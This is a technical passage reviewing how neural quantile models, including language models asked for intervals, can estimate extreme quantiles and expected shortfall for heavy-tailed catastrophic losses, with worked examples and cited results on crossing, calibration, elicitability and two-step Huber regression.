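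*Generative Bayesian Computation as a Scalable Alternative to Gaussian Process Surrogates* (Polson and Sokolov, 2026) uses implicit quantile networks as a general way to imitate slow computer simulations. The network did better than established statistical methods in 12 of 14 comparisons, but its intervals were often too narrow. On 133 crash-test measurements, intervals meant to contain 90% of outcomes contained 80%, and pooling five networks raised this to 83%. On simulated data with sudden jumps, coverage fell from 89% with two input variables to 85% with four.

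### When quantiles cross

Nothing in either design forces a higher level to have a higher answer. Suppose a network returns these quantiles for one situation:

| Level | Answer | After sorting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.99 | 120 | 95 |
| 0.999 | 95 | 120 |

The original answers imply a 1% chance of a loss above 120 but only a 0.1% chance of a loss above 95. That is impossible because every loss above 120 is also above 95, so a loss between 95 and 120 would have a probability of −0.9%. Erdmann and colleagues call this error crossing, and it occurred in about 3.1% of cases in their unconstrained network with τ as an input. *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* (2025) shows crossing in separately fitted quantiles of test results, among pupils with high earlier scores, for whom the test's maximum mark left little room between the quantiles.

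The easiest remedy is to sort the answers, which never increases the total pinball loss. The pinball loss is τ × (L − q) + max(q − L, 0), and only the product τ × q depends on which answer goes with which level. Matching larger answers with higher levels maximizes the sum of these products, which minimizes the total loss because they are subtracted. In the table, swapping 95 and 120 lowers the total by (0.999 − 0.99) × 25 = 0.225, whatever the outcome. But sorting requires answers at several levels, so it can't correct the answer to a single query.

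A fixed-level network can prevent crossing by building each answer from the one below it. It outputs a starting value and a series of gaps, and passes each gap through a function whose output is always positive. Shen and colleagues use the average of all the quantiles as the starting value. In a simulation with 512 records and a wave-shaped relationship, the constraint also improved accuracy. Their network's average error at level 0.95 was 0.228, compared with 0.301 for an unconstrained network. At the median, the errors were 0.180 and 0.228.

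*Non-Crossing Deep Quantile Regression for Distributional Survival Prediction* (2026) applies the same idea to the logarithms of survival times, so each step multiplies the previous quantile instead of adding to it. This would also suit heavy-tailed losses. In the standard example, the quantiles at 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 are 3.2, 10 and 31.6. The gap between them grows from 6.8 to 21.6, but each quantile is about 3.2 times the one before, so their logarithms are evenly spaced.

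Predicting the gaps between quantiles requires a fixed list of levels. When τ is an input, the equivalent remedy is to make the whole network non-decreasing in τ. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) gives a short proof that non-negative weights are enough if the functions between layers never decrease. Raising the input then never lowers any value in the first layer, hence in the second, and so on to the output. The paper's network keeps its weights non-negative by squaring unconstrained numbers. Only the weights on the path from τ to the output need this constraint, since a quantile may rise or fall with x. The cosine embedding doesn't fit this scheme because cosines rise and fall as τ increases.

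Erdmann and colleagues instead use a lattice network, which interpolates between learned values in a table. Neighbouring entries are kept in order along τ, so the predicted quantiles cannot cross. The lattice's average coverage gap was 6.1 points, better than the unconstrained network's 7.5 but worse than the fixed-level network's 5.2. It was also slow, taking more than two seconds per query on a laptop.

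A milder approach adds a penalty that discourages crossing without ruling it out. For levels above one half, Polson and Sokolov add an extra penalty for answers below the outcome, and they acknowledge that this biases the estimates. With their default settings at τ = 0.99, each unit of underestimation adds 0.543 to the loss, and each unit of overestimation adds 0.004. The expected loss is then smallest at the quantile of level 0.543/0.547, or about 0.993. In the standard example, the answer would be 11.7 instead of 10.

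Preventing crossing puts the answers in order but doesn't make them accurate. Answers of 40, 41 and 42 would be in order even if the true 99.9% quantile were 1,000.

### Searching with probability questions

Some models only estimate the probability that a loss exceeds a given threshold c. They can still be used to answer quantile queries, because q(τ) is the smallest c for which that probability is at most 1 − τ. Bisection finds this value by repeatedly evaluating the model at the midpoint of a range that contains it. If the probability there is above 1 − τ, the search continues in the upper half, and otherwise in the lower half. Twenty evaluations narrow a range of one million units to less than one unit.

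*Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2026) makes this search exact for a language model that writes numbers digit by digit. On a three-digit scale, a loss above 237 must have a first digit above 2, or start with 2 and have a second digit above 3, or start with 23 and have a third digit above 7. The model already assigns a probability to each next digit, so a single pass through it gives all the terms needed to calculate the probability of a loss above 237, without sampling.

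The same calculation lets the model learn from records that give only a bound, such as "at least 200 dead". Yan and colleagues tested this on the running times of programs for graphics processors, after cutting off 45% of the training runs with artificial time limits. They forecast whether each program would exceed a fixed time budget. The mean squared error of the forecast probabilities was 0.128, compared with 0.155 when they discarded the cut-off runs. However, the scale must be fixed in advance, and no quantile can exceed the scale's largest value.

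Bisection adds almost no error of its own, but it passes on errors in the model's probabilities. In the standard example, the 99.9% quantile is 31.6. If a model doubles every probability, the search returns 44.7, which is 41% too high. For an exponential loss with the same mean, the same mistake raises the answer by only 10%, from 13.8 to 15.2. Heavy tails magnify errors because the probability falls slowly as c increases. If the model never gives a probability below 0.2%, no threshold reaches the required 0.1%, and the search ends at the top of the user's chosen range.

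Probabilities that a language model states in words have further problems:

- **Rounding.** In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), 61% of the confidence levels stated by reasoning models were multiples of 5%. If a model rounded every probability this way, anything below 2.5% would become zero. In the standard example, the search would return 6.3 for both the 99% and the 99.9% quantile, when the true values are 10 and 31.6.
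- **Reversals.** *OptimismBench* (2026) includes questions whose probabilities should rise or fall steadily with some quantity. Five models reversed the expected order in 28% to 33% of the English items. One such reversal early in a bisection can discard the half of the range that contains the quantile.
- **Totals above 100%.** *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked for a confidence level for each of four mutually exclusive answers. The average totals ranged from about 135% to 315%, so the numbers didn't form a probability distribution at all.

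If we ask about many thresholds, we can sort the probabilities before reading off the quantile. This fixes reversals, but not rounding or inflated totals. The digit method avoids all three problems because its probabilities all come from a single distribution.

### Asking a language model for the number

A user can also ask a language model for a quantile directly. Researchers usually test this by asking for an interval, which is equivalent to two quantile queries. The ends of a 90% interval are the quantiles at 0.05 and 0.95, and the upper end of a 99.8% interval is the quantile at 0.999.

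| Test | Intended coverage | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Rough estimates, small models, 2025 | 99% | 65% on average |
| Population statistics, eleven models, 2026 | 95% | 9% to 44% |
| Forecasts from news, eleven models, 2026 | 90% | 62% to 79% |

The first row comes from *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on questions such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Coverage stayed roughly flat as the requested level rose from 90% to 99.8%, which suggests that asking for a more extreme quantile barely changed the answer. This is the most relevant finding for catastrophes, although the models were small and are now old. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model behaves as if it could perceive only part of its own distribution, without the tails. When they instead read the probabilities that GPT-4o-mini assigned to possible answers,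 coverage at the 99% level rose from 64% to 90%.

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMs on figures such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. These are fixed facts, so the models' intervals express doubt about a number instead of the spread of a random loss. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) comes closer to the problem of future harm, with 1,000 questions about quantities that were still unknown when the models' training data ended. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with intervals that contained 79% of the outcomes. In a comparison of three models, coverage fell further below the intended level as that level rose from 80% to 95%. Coverage was also lower for larger true values. Above 100,000, most models covered less than 65% of the outcomes, and several covered less than half.

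In the two 2026 studies, Hobor and colleagues found no consistent benefit from longer reasoning, while Qin and Andriushchenko found that it generally improved coverage. For example, coverage rose from 65% to 73% for Claude Opus 4.5, but it did not improve for GPT-5.1. Qin and Andriushchenko also found that newer models usually did better than their predecessors.

*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) uses the pinball loss to train small networks that read quantiles from a language model's internal state. The training targets are numbers sampled from the same model, so the networks estimate the quantiles of that model's predictions and reproduce any overconfidence in them.

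Epstein and colleagues largely repaired the coverage with conformal prediction, as did Hobor and colleagues. This method measures how far the intervals miss on questions with known answers, then widens new intervals to match. The number of known answers limits how high the intervals' coverage level can be. In Epstein and colleagues' version, a 99% interval needs at least 99 known answers, and a 99.8% interval needs at least 499. With exactly 499, the largest miss alone determines the correction to the 99.8% interval.

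## How are quantile answers turned into an expected shortfall?

ES at level α is the average of the quantiles from α to 1, so a learned quantile model can estimate it in three steps:

1. Choose n levels between α and 1.
2. Query the model for the quantile at each level, in the situation x of interest.
3. Take a weighted average of the answers. The weight of each answer is the share of the range from α to 1 that its level represents.

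The simplest version divides the range into n equal cells and queries the middle of each, so every answer has a weight of 1/n. At α = 0.99, ten cells have midpoints at 0.9905, 0.9915 and so on up to 0.9995. For the hazard that causes a loss of 1,000 with probability 0.4% and a loss of 50 with probability 2%, the first six quantiles are 50 and the last four are 1,000, so the average is 430, which is exactly the ES.

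Expected shortfall is harder to estimate for a loss with no upper bound, because its quantiles grow without limit as the level approaches 1. The estimate then depends heavily on which quantile levels are used and how high they go.

### Equally spaced levels

In the standard example, q(τ) = (1−τ)^(−1/2) and ES at 0.99 is 20. The quantiles at the ten midpoints run from 10.3 to 44.7 and average 18.1, which is about 10% too low. Almost all of the error comes from the top cell, between 0.999 and 1, where the quantiles average 63.2 but the midpoint quantile is 44.7. The midpoint quantile is below the cell's average whenever the quantile curve bends upwards across the cell, as it does throughout a Pareto tail.

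Adding levels reduces the error slowly, in proportion to n^(−(1−ξ)), where n is the number of levels. In the standard example, the estimate is still 1% too low with a thousand midpoints. With ξ = 0.8, it is 41% too low with ten midpoints and 17% too low with a thousand.

Querying the ends of the cells is worse. The lower ends of the ten cells give an estimate of 15.9. The upper ends give no finite estimate, because the top cell ends at level 1, where the quantile is infinite. The trapezoidal rule averages the two ends of each cell, so it fails for the same reason.

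### Levels packed towards 1

The levels can instead be closer together where the quantile rises fastest. Let v take equally spaced values between 0 and 1, and query the level τ = 1 − (1−α)v². These levels crowd towards 1 as v approaches 0. Each one represents a share of the range proportional to 2v, so the formula for ES becomes

ES(α) = ∫ 2v × q(1 − (1−α)v²) dv, with v running from 0 to 1.

In the standard example at α = 0.99, the quantile at the queried level is 10/v. Multiplying it by the weight 2v gives 20 for every v, so a single query gives the exact ES. A single query is also exact for another Pareto tail if the power of v is p = 1/(1−ξ) instead of 2 and the weight is p × v^(p−1).

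Designing the spacing requires knowing ξ, but even a rough value helps. The table gives the error from ten midpoints when the spacing is designed for ξ = 0.5, including cases where the true value differs.

| True ξ | Equal spacing | Spacing designed for ξ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.4% low | 0.2% high |
| 0.5 | 9.6% low | exact |
| 0.8 | 41% low | 16% low |

The drawback is that the result relies more on the model's answers at extreme quantile levels. The highest of the ten levels is now 0.999975 instead of 0.9995, so the model has to estimate the loss that is exceeded once in 40,000 cases, and few records are long enough to show it.

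A network can also learn which quantile levels to use. In *Fully Parameterized Quantile Function for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a second network chooses them to minimise the average gap between the quantile curve and a staircase approximation to it. That average covers all levels from 0 to 1, so estimating ES would need a version restricted to the tail.

### Random levels

An implicit quantile network takes τ as an input and is trained on random levels. Many systems also use random levels to estimate ES. They draw each τ uniformly between α and 1 and average the answers. If the answers are correct, the estimate is unbiased.

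The average can be very noisy, however. Each answer is in effect a random loss from the worst 1−α of outcomes, so averaging 32 answers is no more precise than averaging 32 actual losses from the tail. *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) notes that when tails are heavy and the level is high, estimates from simulated losses typically have a much larger error for ES than for the quantile.

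The variance depends on the average of the squared quantiles,

(1/(1−α)) × ∫ q(τ)² dτ, with τ running from α to 1.

For a Pareto loss, q(τ)² is proportional to (1−τ)^(−2ξ), and this integral is finite only if ξ is below 1/2. Then the standard deviation of the estimate, as a fraction of ES, is ξ/√(n(1−2ξ)). With 32 levels, that is 5% for ξ = 0.2 and 16% for ξ = 0.4. If ξ is 1/2 or more, as in the standard example, the variance is infinite however many levels the user draws.

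In practice, most estimates are then too low and a few are far too high. At α = 0.99, the levels above 0.9999 contribute 10% of ES in the standard example, but 72% of batches of 32 random levels include none of them. A network with the cosine embedding gives a finite answer even at τ = 1, so its estimates have finite variance. But the variance is finite because the network's answers near τ = 1 are too low, which also makes its estimates too low on average.

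The change of variable used for packed levels also solves this problem. If v is drawn at random and each answer is weighted by 2v, every draw in the standard example gives exactly 20, so the variance is zero. ξ doesn't have to be exact here either. Spacing designed for a tail index of ξ′ gives a finite variance as long as the true ξ is below (1+ξ′)/2, so spacing designed for 0.5 keeps the variance finite for any true ξ below 0.75.

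Packing levels more mildly towards the bad tail may not be enough to make the variance finite. *Tail-Safe Hedging* (Zhang, 2025) draws levels from the whole range with a probability density that rises exponentially towards the bad tail, then reweights the answers to correct for this. This reduces the noise by putting more tail levels in each batch. But the density stays finite at the extreme end, so the variance is still infinite when ξ is 1/2 or more. The paper's guarantee for the estimate assumes bounded losses, which excludes such tails.

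### The part beyond the last query

Queries often have to stop below 1, either because the network has no higher output or because the user doesn't trust its higher answers. Suppose they stop at 0.999 in the standard example, and the average over the levels from 0.99 to 0.999 is exact. The remaining levels are only a tenth of the range, but they contribute 32% of ES. There are three simple ways to treat them:

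- Counting them as zero gives 13.7, which is 32% too low.
- Averaging only the levels below 0.999 gives 15.2, which is 24% too low.
- Using the last answer, 31.6, for all of them gives 16.8, which is 16% too low.

The general formulas follow from the Pareto quantile q(τ) = c(1−τ)^(−ξ), where c sets the scale. Let δ be the probability beyond the last query, so that the last level is 1−δ. Integrating q from α to 1 gives c(1−α)^(1−ξ)/(1−ξ), and integrating it from 1−δ to 1 gives cδ^(1−ξ)/(1−ξ). Dividing the second result by the first gives

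share of ES left out = (δ/(1−α))^(1−ξ).

Holding the last answer flat replaces the second integral with δ × cδ^(−ξ), or cδ^(1−ξ). This is 1−ξ times the correct value, so the estimate still misses a fraction ξ of the part beyond the last query:

flat-tail error = ξ × (δ/(1−α))^(1−ξ), as a share of ES.

At α = 0.99, the formulas give:

| ξ | Share left out, last query at 0.999 | Flat-tail error | Share left out, last query at 0.9999 | Flat-tail error |
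|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16% | 3% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 16% | 10% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 63% | 50% | 40% | 32% |

To reduce the flat-tail error to 1%, the last query must be for a loss exceeded about once in 4,200 cases if ξ is 0.2, once in 250,000 if it is 0.5, and once in 330 billion if it is 0.8. Adding queries is therefore impractical for the heaviest tails, and a fitted tail has to replace the flat piece. If ξ is 1 or more, ES is infinite, but any finite set of queries still gives a finite estimate, so a user can't tell from the estimate alone that ES is infinite.

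Storti and Wang measured the error from leaving out the most extreme quantiles in *Nonparametric Expected Shortfall Forecasting Incorporating Weighted Quantiles* (2020). They simulated 1,000 series of daily returns with fairly light tails (ξ = 0.1) and estimated ES at level 0.975, where the true value was 1.743. A plain average of 50 quantiles between 0.975 and 0.995 was off by 0.144, or 8%. When the quantiles stopped at 0.985, the error was 0.278, or 16%.

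Using more quantiles in the same range made the plain average less accurate. The error was 0.106 with three quantiles up to 0.995 and 0.144 with 50, because the weight on the most extreme quantile fell from a third to a fiftieth.

Storti and Wang fit the weights to past returns, along with a constant that makes up for the missing tail. With 50 quantiles, this reduced the error to less than 0.01 for every stopping point they tried. The fitted weights tended to be largest at the most extreme level and near 0.975. But the correction is based on only 1,900 days of recorded losses, so it can't account for a kind of disaster that didn't occur in that period.

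### Errors in the answers themselves

So far, the quantiles have been exact. A trained network's answers, written q̂(τ), contain errors, but there is a simple limit on how much these can distort ES. The difference between two averages is the average of the differences, and its size is at most the average size of the differences:

|estimated ES − ES| = (1/(1−α)) × |∫ (q̂(τ) − q(τ)) dτ| ≤ (1/(1−α)) × ∫ |q̂(τ) − q(τ)| dτ,

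with τ running from α to 1 in both integrals. The error in ES is therefore at most the average absolute quantile error over the tail. It equals that average when all the errors have the same sign, and otherwise they partly cancel. Any error from the averaging rule comes on top of this. Crossing quantiles do no extra harm if all the answers have equal weight, because sorting them leaves their average unchanged.

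The guarantee requires small errors in the tail, not just a small average error across all levels. *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates* (Prashanth and Bhat, 2019) proves that the error in ES is at most 1/(1−α) times the average absolute error over all levels, so at α = 0.99 the bound is 100 times that average.

An error that large is possible. Suppose a network outputs the correct quantiles for the standard example up to level 0.99, but outputs 10 at every higher level. Its average error across all levels is only 0.1, but its estimate of ES is 10 instead of 20.

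The training loss hardly reveals the problem either. For the standard example, the lowest possible expected pinball loss, averaged over all levels, is 0.3333, and the network with the flat tail achieves 0.3335. The training loss can therefore level off near its minimum while the ES estimate is half the true value.

Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, prove a related bound for a network that estimates the future costs of a robot's actions. Their bound on the error in ES is the root-mean-square quantile error over all levels, divided by √(1−α). They note that calculating this quantile error requires knowing the true distribution, and they use the low training loss as evidence that it is small. Their experiments use α = 0.5, where the bound is about 1.4 times the quantile error. At α = 0.99, it would be 10 times the quantile error. For a Pareto loss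 with ξ of 1/2 or more, the root-mean-square error of any network with bounded answers is infinite, so the bound places no limit on the error in ES.

### How published systems take the average

In *Quantile-based modeling of scale dynamics in financial returns*, Liu and Luger (2026) use equally spaced levels. Their model estimates the current spread of returns and multiplies it by fixed quantiles of the rescaled past returns. For losses, their levels would be 1 − i(1−α)/N for i from 1 to N. This rule queries the lower end of each cell, so its estimates tend to be too low. They repeat the calculation for five definitions of spread and average the results.

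The procedure starts with N = 4 quantile levels and increases N until the estimate changes by less than 0.0001. When the tail is heavy, a small change doesn't guarantee a small remaining error. With exact quantiles for the standard example, the procedure would stop at about 1,700 levels, with an estimate still 0.35 too low. That error is 3,500 times the tolerance, but less than 2% of the expected shortfall.

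Liu and Luger tested their forecasts on simulated returns whose volatility rises more after losses than after gains. For symmetric returns at level 0.99, the average error of the better of their two models was 0.165 with ξ = 0.05 and 0.292 with ξ = 0.2. These figures include both the averaging error and errors in the quantiles.

Random levels are common in risk-averse reinforcement learning, which trains programs to earn rewards while limiting their worst costs. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) draws τ only from the range between α and 1. It sorts the random levels, queries the model at the midpoint between each pair of neighbours, and weights each answer by the gap between those two levels instead of taking a plain average. It uses 32 quantiles.

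This weighting prevents the infinite variance of a plain random average. An answer can be very large only if its level is very close to 1, and the gap around such a level is so narrow that the answer's contribution stays bounded for any ξ below 1. The midpoint rule still tends to underestimate, and with 32 equal gaps the estimate in the standard example would be about 5% too low.

Keswani and colleagues take a plain average of the network's answers at 32 random quantile levels. They use this average to choose actions, but they set the strength of the penalty for unsafe behaviour from the worst costs in recent episodes, so an underestimate by the network can't directly weaken the penalty.

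A network trained on all quantile levels can also make more cautious choices without retraining. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a simulation in which a network controls the stock of a shop with occasional surges in demand. Choosing actions by averaging quantiles sampled at random from the worst 5% of outcomes, instead of from the whole range, reduced the average loss in the worst 5% from 57.5 to 55.3.

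McCarthy and colleagues had less success with strict limits. In two simulated navigation tasks, they trained a program to keep its average cost over the worst half of episodes below 10. When a quantile network supplied the estimates, the actual averages were 14.3 and 25.8. A method that estimates ES as an ordinary mean, using an adjustable threshold, reduced them to 9.0 and 13.0. McCarthy and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of optimising a program against the quantile-based estimate. They did not measure how accurate the estimates were, so underestimated costs may also have contributed.

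## Can a network be trained on expected shortfall directly?

An average of quantile answers depends heavily on the most extreme levels, where a network has the fewest records to learn from. A network can't avoid this by learning only ES(x), the expected shortfall in situation x, because no training loss has an average that is lowest when the output equals ES, the way the average pinball loss is lowest at the quantile. But a network can learn ES if it or a second network also learns the quantile at level α.

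### Why no scoring rule works for ES alone

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a reported number once the loss has occurred. Statisticians call a quantity elicitable if, under some scoring rule, only its true value minimizes the expected penalty. The squared error elicits the mean, and the pinball loss elicits quantiles.

Two losses are enough to show that ES isn't elicitable. At α = 0.9, a guaranteed loss of 10 has an ES of 10. A 5% chance of losing 20 also has an ES of 10, because 0.05 × 20/0.1 = 10. If a scoring rule elicited ES, a report of 10 would have the lowest expected penalty for both.

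If a fair coin decides which of the two losses applies, the expected penalty of any report is the average of its expected penalties for the two losses, so 10 would still be the best report. But the mixture has a 2.5% chance of losing 20 and a 50% chance of losing 10, so its worst 10% of outcomes consists of 2.5% at 20 and 7.5% at 10. Its ES is therefore (0.5 + 0.75)/0.1 = 12.5, and the scoring rule would favour the wrong answer.

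*Deep Neural Expected Shortfall Regression with Tail-Robustness* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) credits the general result to a 2011 article by Tilmann Gneiting. That result applies to rules that must work for a wide range of losses. If every loss were a rescaled copy of the standard example, ES would always be twice the quantile, and a network could learn it by applying the pinball loss to half its output. But this would assume the shape of the tail, which is usually the main uncertainty.

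### ES as the minimum of a function

Rockafellar and Uryasev's 1999 paper computes ES by minimising a function of a threshold c:

m(c) = c + E[(L − c)+]/(1−α).

Here (L − c)+ is the amount by which the loss exceeds c, or zero if it doesn't. Rearranging the terms shows that m(c) is the mean loss plus 1/(1−α) times the expected pinball loss of the answer c. Its lowest point is therefore at the quantile q(α), where m adds to the quantile the average excess over it in the worst 1−α of outcomes, which gives ES. The slope of m is the slope of the expected pinball loss divided by 1−α:

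(F(c) − α)/(1−α).

At α = 0.99, for the hazard that causes a loss of 1,000 with probability 0.4% and a loss of 50 with probability 2%, m is 500 when c = 0, 430 when c = 50 and 1,000 when c = 1,000. The lowest value, 430, is the mean loss of 5 plus 100 times the lowest expected pinball loss, 4.25.

The formula doesn't directly give a network that predicts ES, because ES is the minimum value and training finds the c that produces it. A network that chooses c(x) to minimise the average of m over many situations learns the quantile in each. The minimum average is a single number, the average ES over all the situations.

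*Expected Shortfall Regression via Optimization* (Li, Zhang and He, 2026) aims to estimate ES in each situation by minimisation. An earlier method, superquantile regression, uses the ES of prediction errors pooled over all situations, and the paper gives a counterexample in which that method finds the wrong coefficients. The new method relies on the fact that ES rises with its level. If a level u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the α-quantile of ES(u) is therefore ES(α). Quantiles are elicitable, so ES(α) can be found by minimisation.

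In practice, the method starts with rough ES estimates at many levels for groups of similar situations, then fits a linear formula to them using the pinball loss at level α. The fit needs only levels near α. For α = 0.9, the method's settings would use levels from 0.45 to 0.95, which leaves out the noisiest estimates at the top. The training loss is convex, so the fit can't get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. However, the method predicts ES with a linear formula instead of a network, and the theory assumes that the upper tail has finite variance, which the standard example lacks.

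### Scoring the quantile and ES together

Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, prove that the quantile and ES are elicitable as a pair under mild conditions. Barrera, Crépey and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall*, give a family of scores for the pair. For positive losses, one member of the family simplifies to

S(q, e; L) = (1/e) × [q + (L − q)+/(1−α)] + log e,

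where q is the reported quantile and e the reported ES. The expected score is m(q)/e + log e. For a given q, it is lowest at e = m(q), where it equals 1 + log m(q). The best q is therefore the one that minimises m, which is the quantile, and the best e is then ES.

The coin toss no longer causes a contradiction. The certain loss has a 0.9 quantile of 10 and the 5% chance of losing 20 has a 0.9 quantile of 0, so the best reports of quantile and ES are (10, 10) and (0, 10), and no single report is best for both. The drawback is that an ES estimate can't be scored on its own. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* points out that only joint estimates of the pair can be compared, which also restricts how anyone can test forecasts.

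Joint scores are also awkward to train with. When e is more than twice m(q), the expected score above flattens out as e grows, so a network whose initial ES estimate is much too high gets only a small gradient to lower it. In preliminary trials, Barrera and colleagues found that a simpler two-step method worked best.

Cai, Tan and He (2026), in *Estimation and Inference for the Joint Autoregressive Quantile-Expected Shortfall Model*, compare the two approaches on simulated time series, without networks. In their model, each day's quantile and ES depend on the previous day's values. They used 5,000 days of data and a level of 0.9 to estimate the coefficient for how strongly ES carries over from one day to the next, which was truly 0.65. The average error was −0.01 for their two-step method, and −0.11 and −0.95 for two methods based on joint scores. The 95% confidence intervals contained the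 true value 93%, 84% and 26% of the time, respectively.

In a simpler simulated model, all the methods did about equally well. This supports Cai and colleagues' explanation that the joint scores did badly because they were harder to minimise and required estimating more quantities. Their theory requires a finite sixth moment, which excludes Pareto tails with ξ of 1/6 or more. They also applied the two-step method to stock indices from 2000 to 2019. The ES of the Dow Jones index responded more to losses on the previous day than to gains, whereas a model that responded equally to both fitted Hong Kong's Hang Seng index well.

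### Regression in two steps

The two-step method replaces the joint score with two ordinary training problems:

1. Train a network with the pinball loss to estimate the quantile q̂(x) at level α.
2. Give each record the label q̂(x) + (L − q̂(x))+/(1−α), and train a second network to predict this label from x with the squared error.

Minimizing squared error trains the second network to predict the mean label in each situation, which is m(q̂(x)). This mean equals ES if the first network's quantile estimate, q̂(x), is correct.

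Small errors in the first step barely matter, because the quantile is at the bottom of the curve m, where the slope is zero. If q̂ is wrong by a small amount d, the mean label is too high by about f × d²/(2(1−α)), where f is the probability density of the loss at the quantile. In the standard example at α = 0.99, m(c) = c + 100/c, and the true ES is 20:

| Quantile estimate | Mean label | Mean loss beyond the estimate |
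|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.0 | 10 |
| 8 | 20.5 | 16 |
| 9 | 20.1 | 18 |
| 10 (correct) | 20.0 | 20 |
| 11 | 20.1 | 22 |
| 12 | 20.3 | 24 |

A 10% error in the quantile changes the mean label by about 0.5%. The last column shows a more obvious second step, which averages only the losses beyond the estimated quantile. With that step, the same quantile error causes a 10% error in ES.

Yu and colleagues prove that, for small errors, the quantile error appears only squared in their bound on the ES error. Barrera and colleagues prove a bound that holds for errors of any size and multiplies the quantile error by 2/(1−α). The two results are consistent because m is very steep far below the quantile. If almost every loss exceeds the estimate, the slope is close to −α/(1−α), or −99 at α = 0.99. Above the quantile, the slope is never more than 1, so a quantile estimate that is much too low adds far more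 error to the ES estimate than one that is much too high.

The squared-error result also requires a continuous loss. For the hazard, m has a corner at 50 instead of a flat bottom. A quantile estimate of 45 gives a mean label of 437, and an estimate of 55 gives 433, so errors in the quantile carry over to the mean label at roughly full size.

### Heavy tails and the Huber loss

The labels in the second step are very noisy. At α = 0.99, about 99% of them equal q̂(x), and the rest equal q̂(x) plus 100 times the excess over it. In the standard example, the mean label is 20, but a loss of 1,000 has a label of 99,010. About 1% of samples of 10,000 records contain a loss at least that large, and one such record adds at least 9.9 to the sample's average label. When ξ is 1/2 or more, the variance of the labels is infinite.

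Yu and colleagues therefore replace the squared error with the Huber loss, a standard tool for limiting the influence of extreme records. They first multiply the labels by 1−α, which puts the prediction errors on the same scale as the excesses. For a prediction error u and a threshold H, the Huber loss is

- u²/2 if |u| is at most H
- H × |u| − H²/2 if |u| is larger.

Under squared error, a record's influence on the prediction is proportional to its error u, whereas the Huber loss stops that influence from growing once the error reaches H. This makes training more stable, but it gives less weight to the largest losses, which are a large part of what ES is meant to measure. Because the extreme errors are nearly all on the high side, the estimate becomes too low. In the standard example, setting H to 90 has almost the same effect as capping every loss at 100, and the ES estimate falls from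 20 to 19.

Yu and colleagues prove a limit on this bias. If the excess over the quantile has a finite p-th moment, for some p above 1, then for large enough H

bias in ES ≤ 2ν × H^(1−p)/(1−α),

where ν is a bound on the p-th central moment of the excess. Raising H therefore removes the bias, but it also lets the noise back in. Their rule of thumb raises H as the number of records n grows:

H = s × (n/log n)^0.3,

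where s is the standard deviation of the excesses over the fitted quantile. With 4,096 records, H is 6.4 times s. When they varied the threshold from a tenth of this value to twice it, low thresholds increased the typical error but produced fewer very bad estimates, and high thresholds made bad estimates more likely.

The rule of thumb assumes that the excesses have a finite variance. In the standard example at α = 0.99, with 10,000 records and no inputs, it typically sets H at about 14. The estimate is then about 16, a fifth too low. With a million records, the estimate would be about 19. Repeating the training with higher thresholds is therefore worthwhile for catastrophic losses. If the estimate keeps rising, the Huber loss is underweighting part of the tail.

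### How fast the error shrinks

Yu and colleagues also work out how the error falls as records accumulate. The answer depends on γ, which is the smoothness of the hardest part of the unknown function divided by the number of inputs that part uses. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error shrinks in proportion to

n^(−γs/(2γ+s)),

where s now stands for a number that depends on the tail and the training loss. It is 1 for light tails, 1 − 1/(2p−1) for heavy tails with the Huber loss, and 1 − 1/p for heavy tails with the squared error. The table shows how many times more records it takes to halve the error when γ = 1.

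| Tail | Huber loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 8 | 8 |
| Finite variance (p = 2) | 16 | 32 |
| p = 1.25 | 128 | 2,048 |

A Pareto tail with ξ = 0.8 has finite moments only for p below 1.25, so it is slightly worse than the case in the last row. The chance of an unusually large error also falls much faster with the Huber loss, exponentially instead of as a power law. But all of these bounds contain a factor of 1/(1−α), and they hold for a fixed level α as the number of records grows.

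### Simulated losses and El Niño rainfall

Yu and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 4,096 records and eight inputs. Each network had four hidden layers. The heavy-tailed noise followed a Student t distribution with 2.25 degrees of freedom, which has a tail index of about 0.44. One version of the method trained several levels together and forced ES to rise with the level. For comparison, they included local linear regression, an older method that fits a separate line around each point. The mean squared errors in ES, restated for the upper tail, were:

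| Level | Squared error | Huber loss | Huber loss, levels together | Local linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.102 | 0.064 | 0.079 | 0.366 |
| 0.9 | 0.399 | 0.209 | 0.155 | 0.673 |
| 0.95 | 0.886 | 0.570 | 0.341 | 1.650 |

The Huber loss reduced the error at every level, and training the levels together helped most at the highest levels. With normally distributed noise, the Huber loss still did slightly better than the squared loss, with an error of 0.183 compared with 0.225 at level 0.95. Networks that received the true quantile did barely better than those that learned it, as expected from the theory.

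The networks did not always outperform the older method. In a design with 12 inputs and normal noise, local linear regression had an error of 0.064 at level 0.9, compared with 0.078 for the Huber network. The simulations went no higher than level 0.95, where about 200 of the 4,096 records lie beyond the quantile. The results provide no evidence about levels such as 0.999, where only about four records would lie beyond it.

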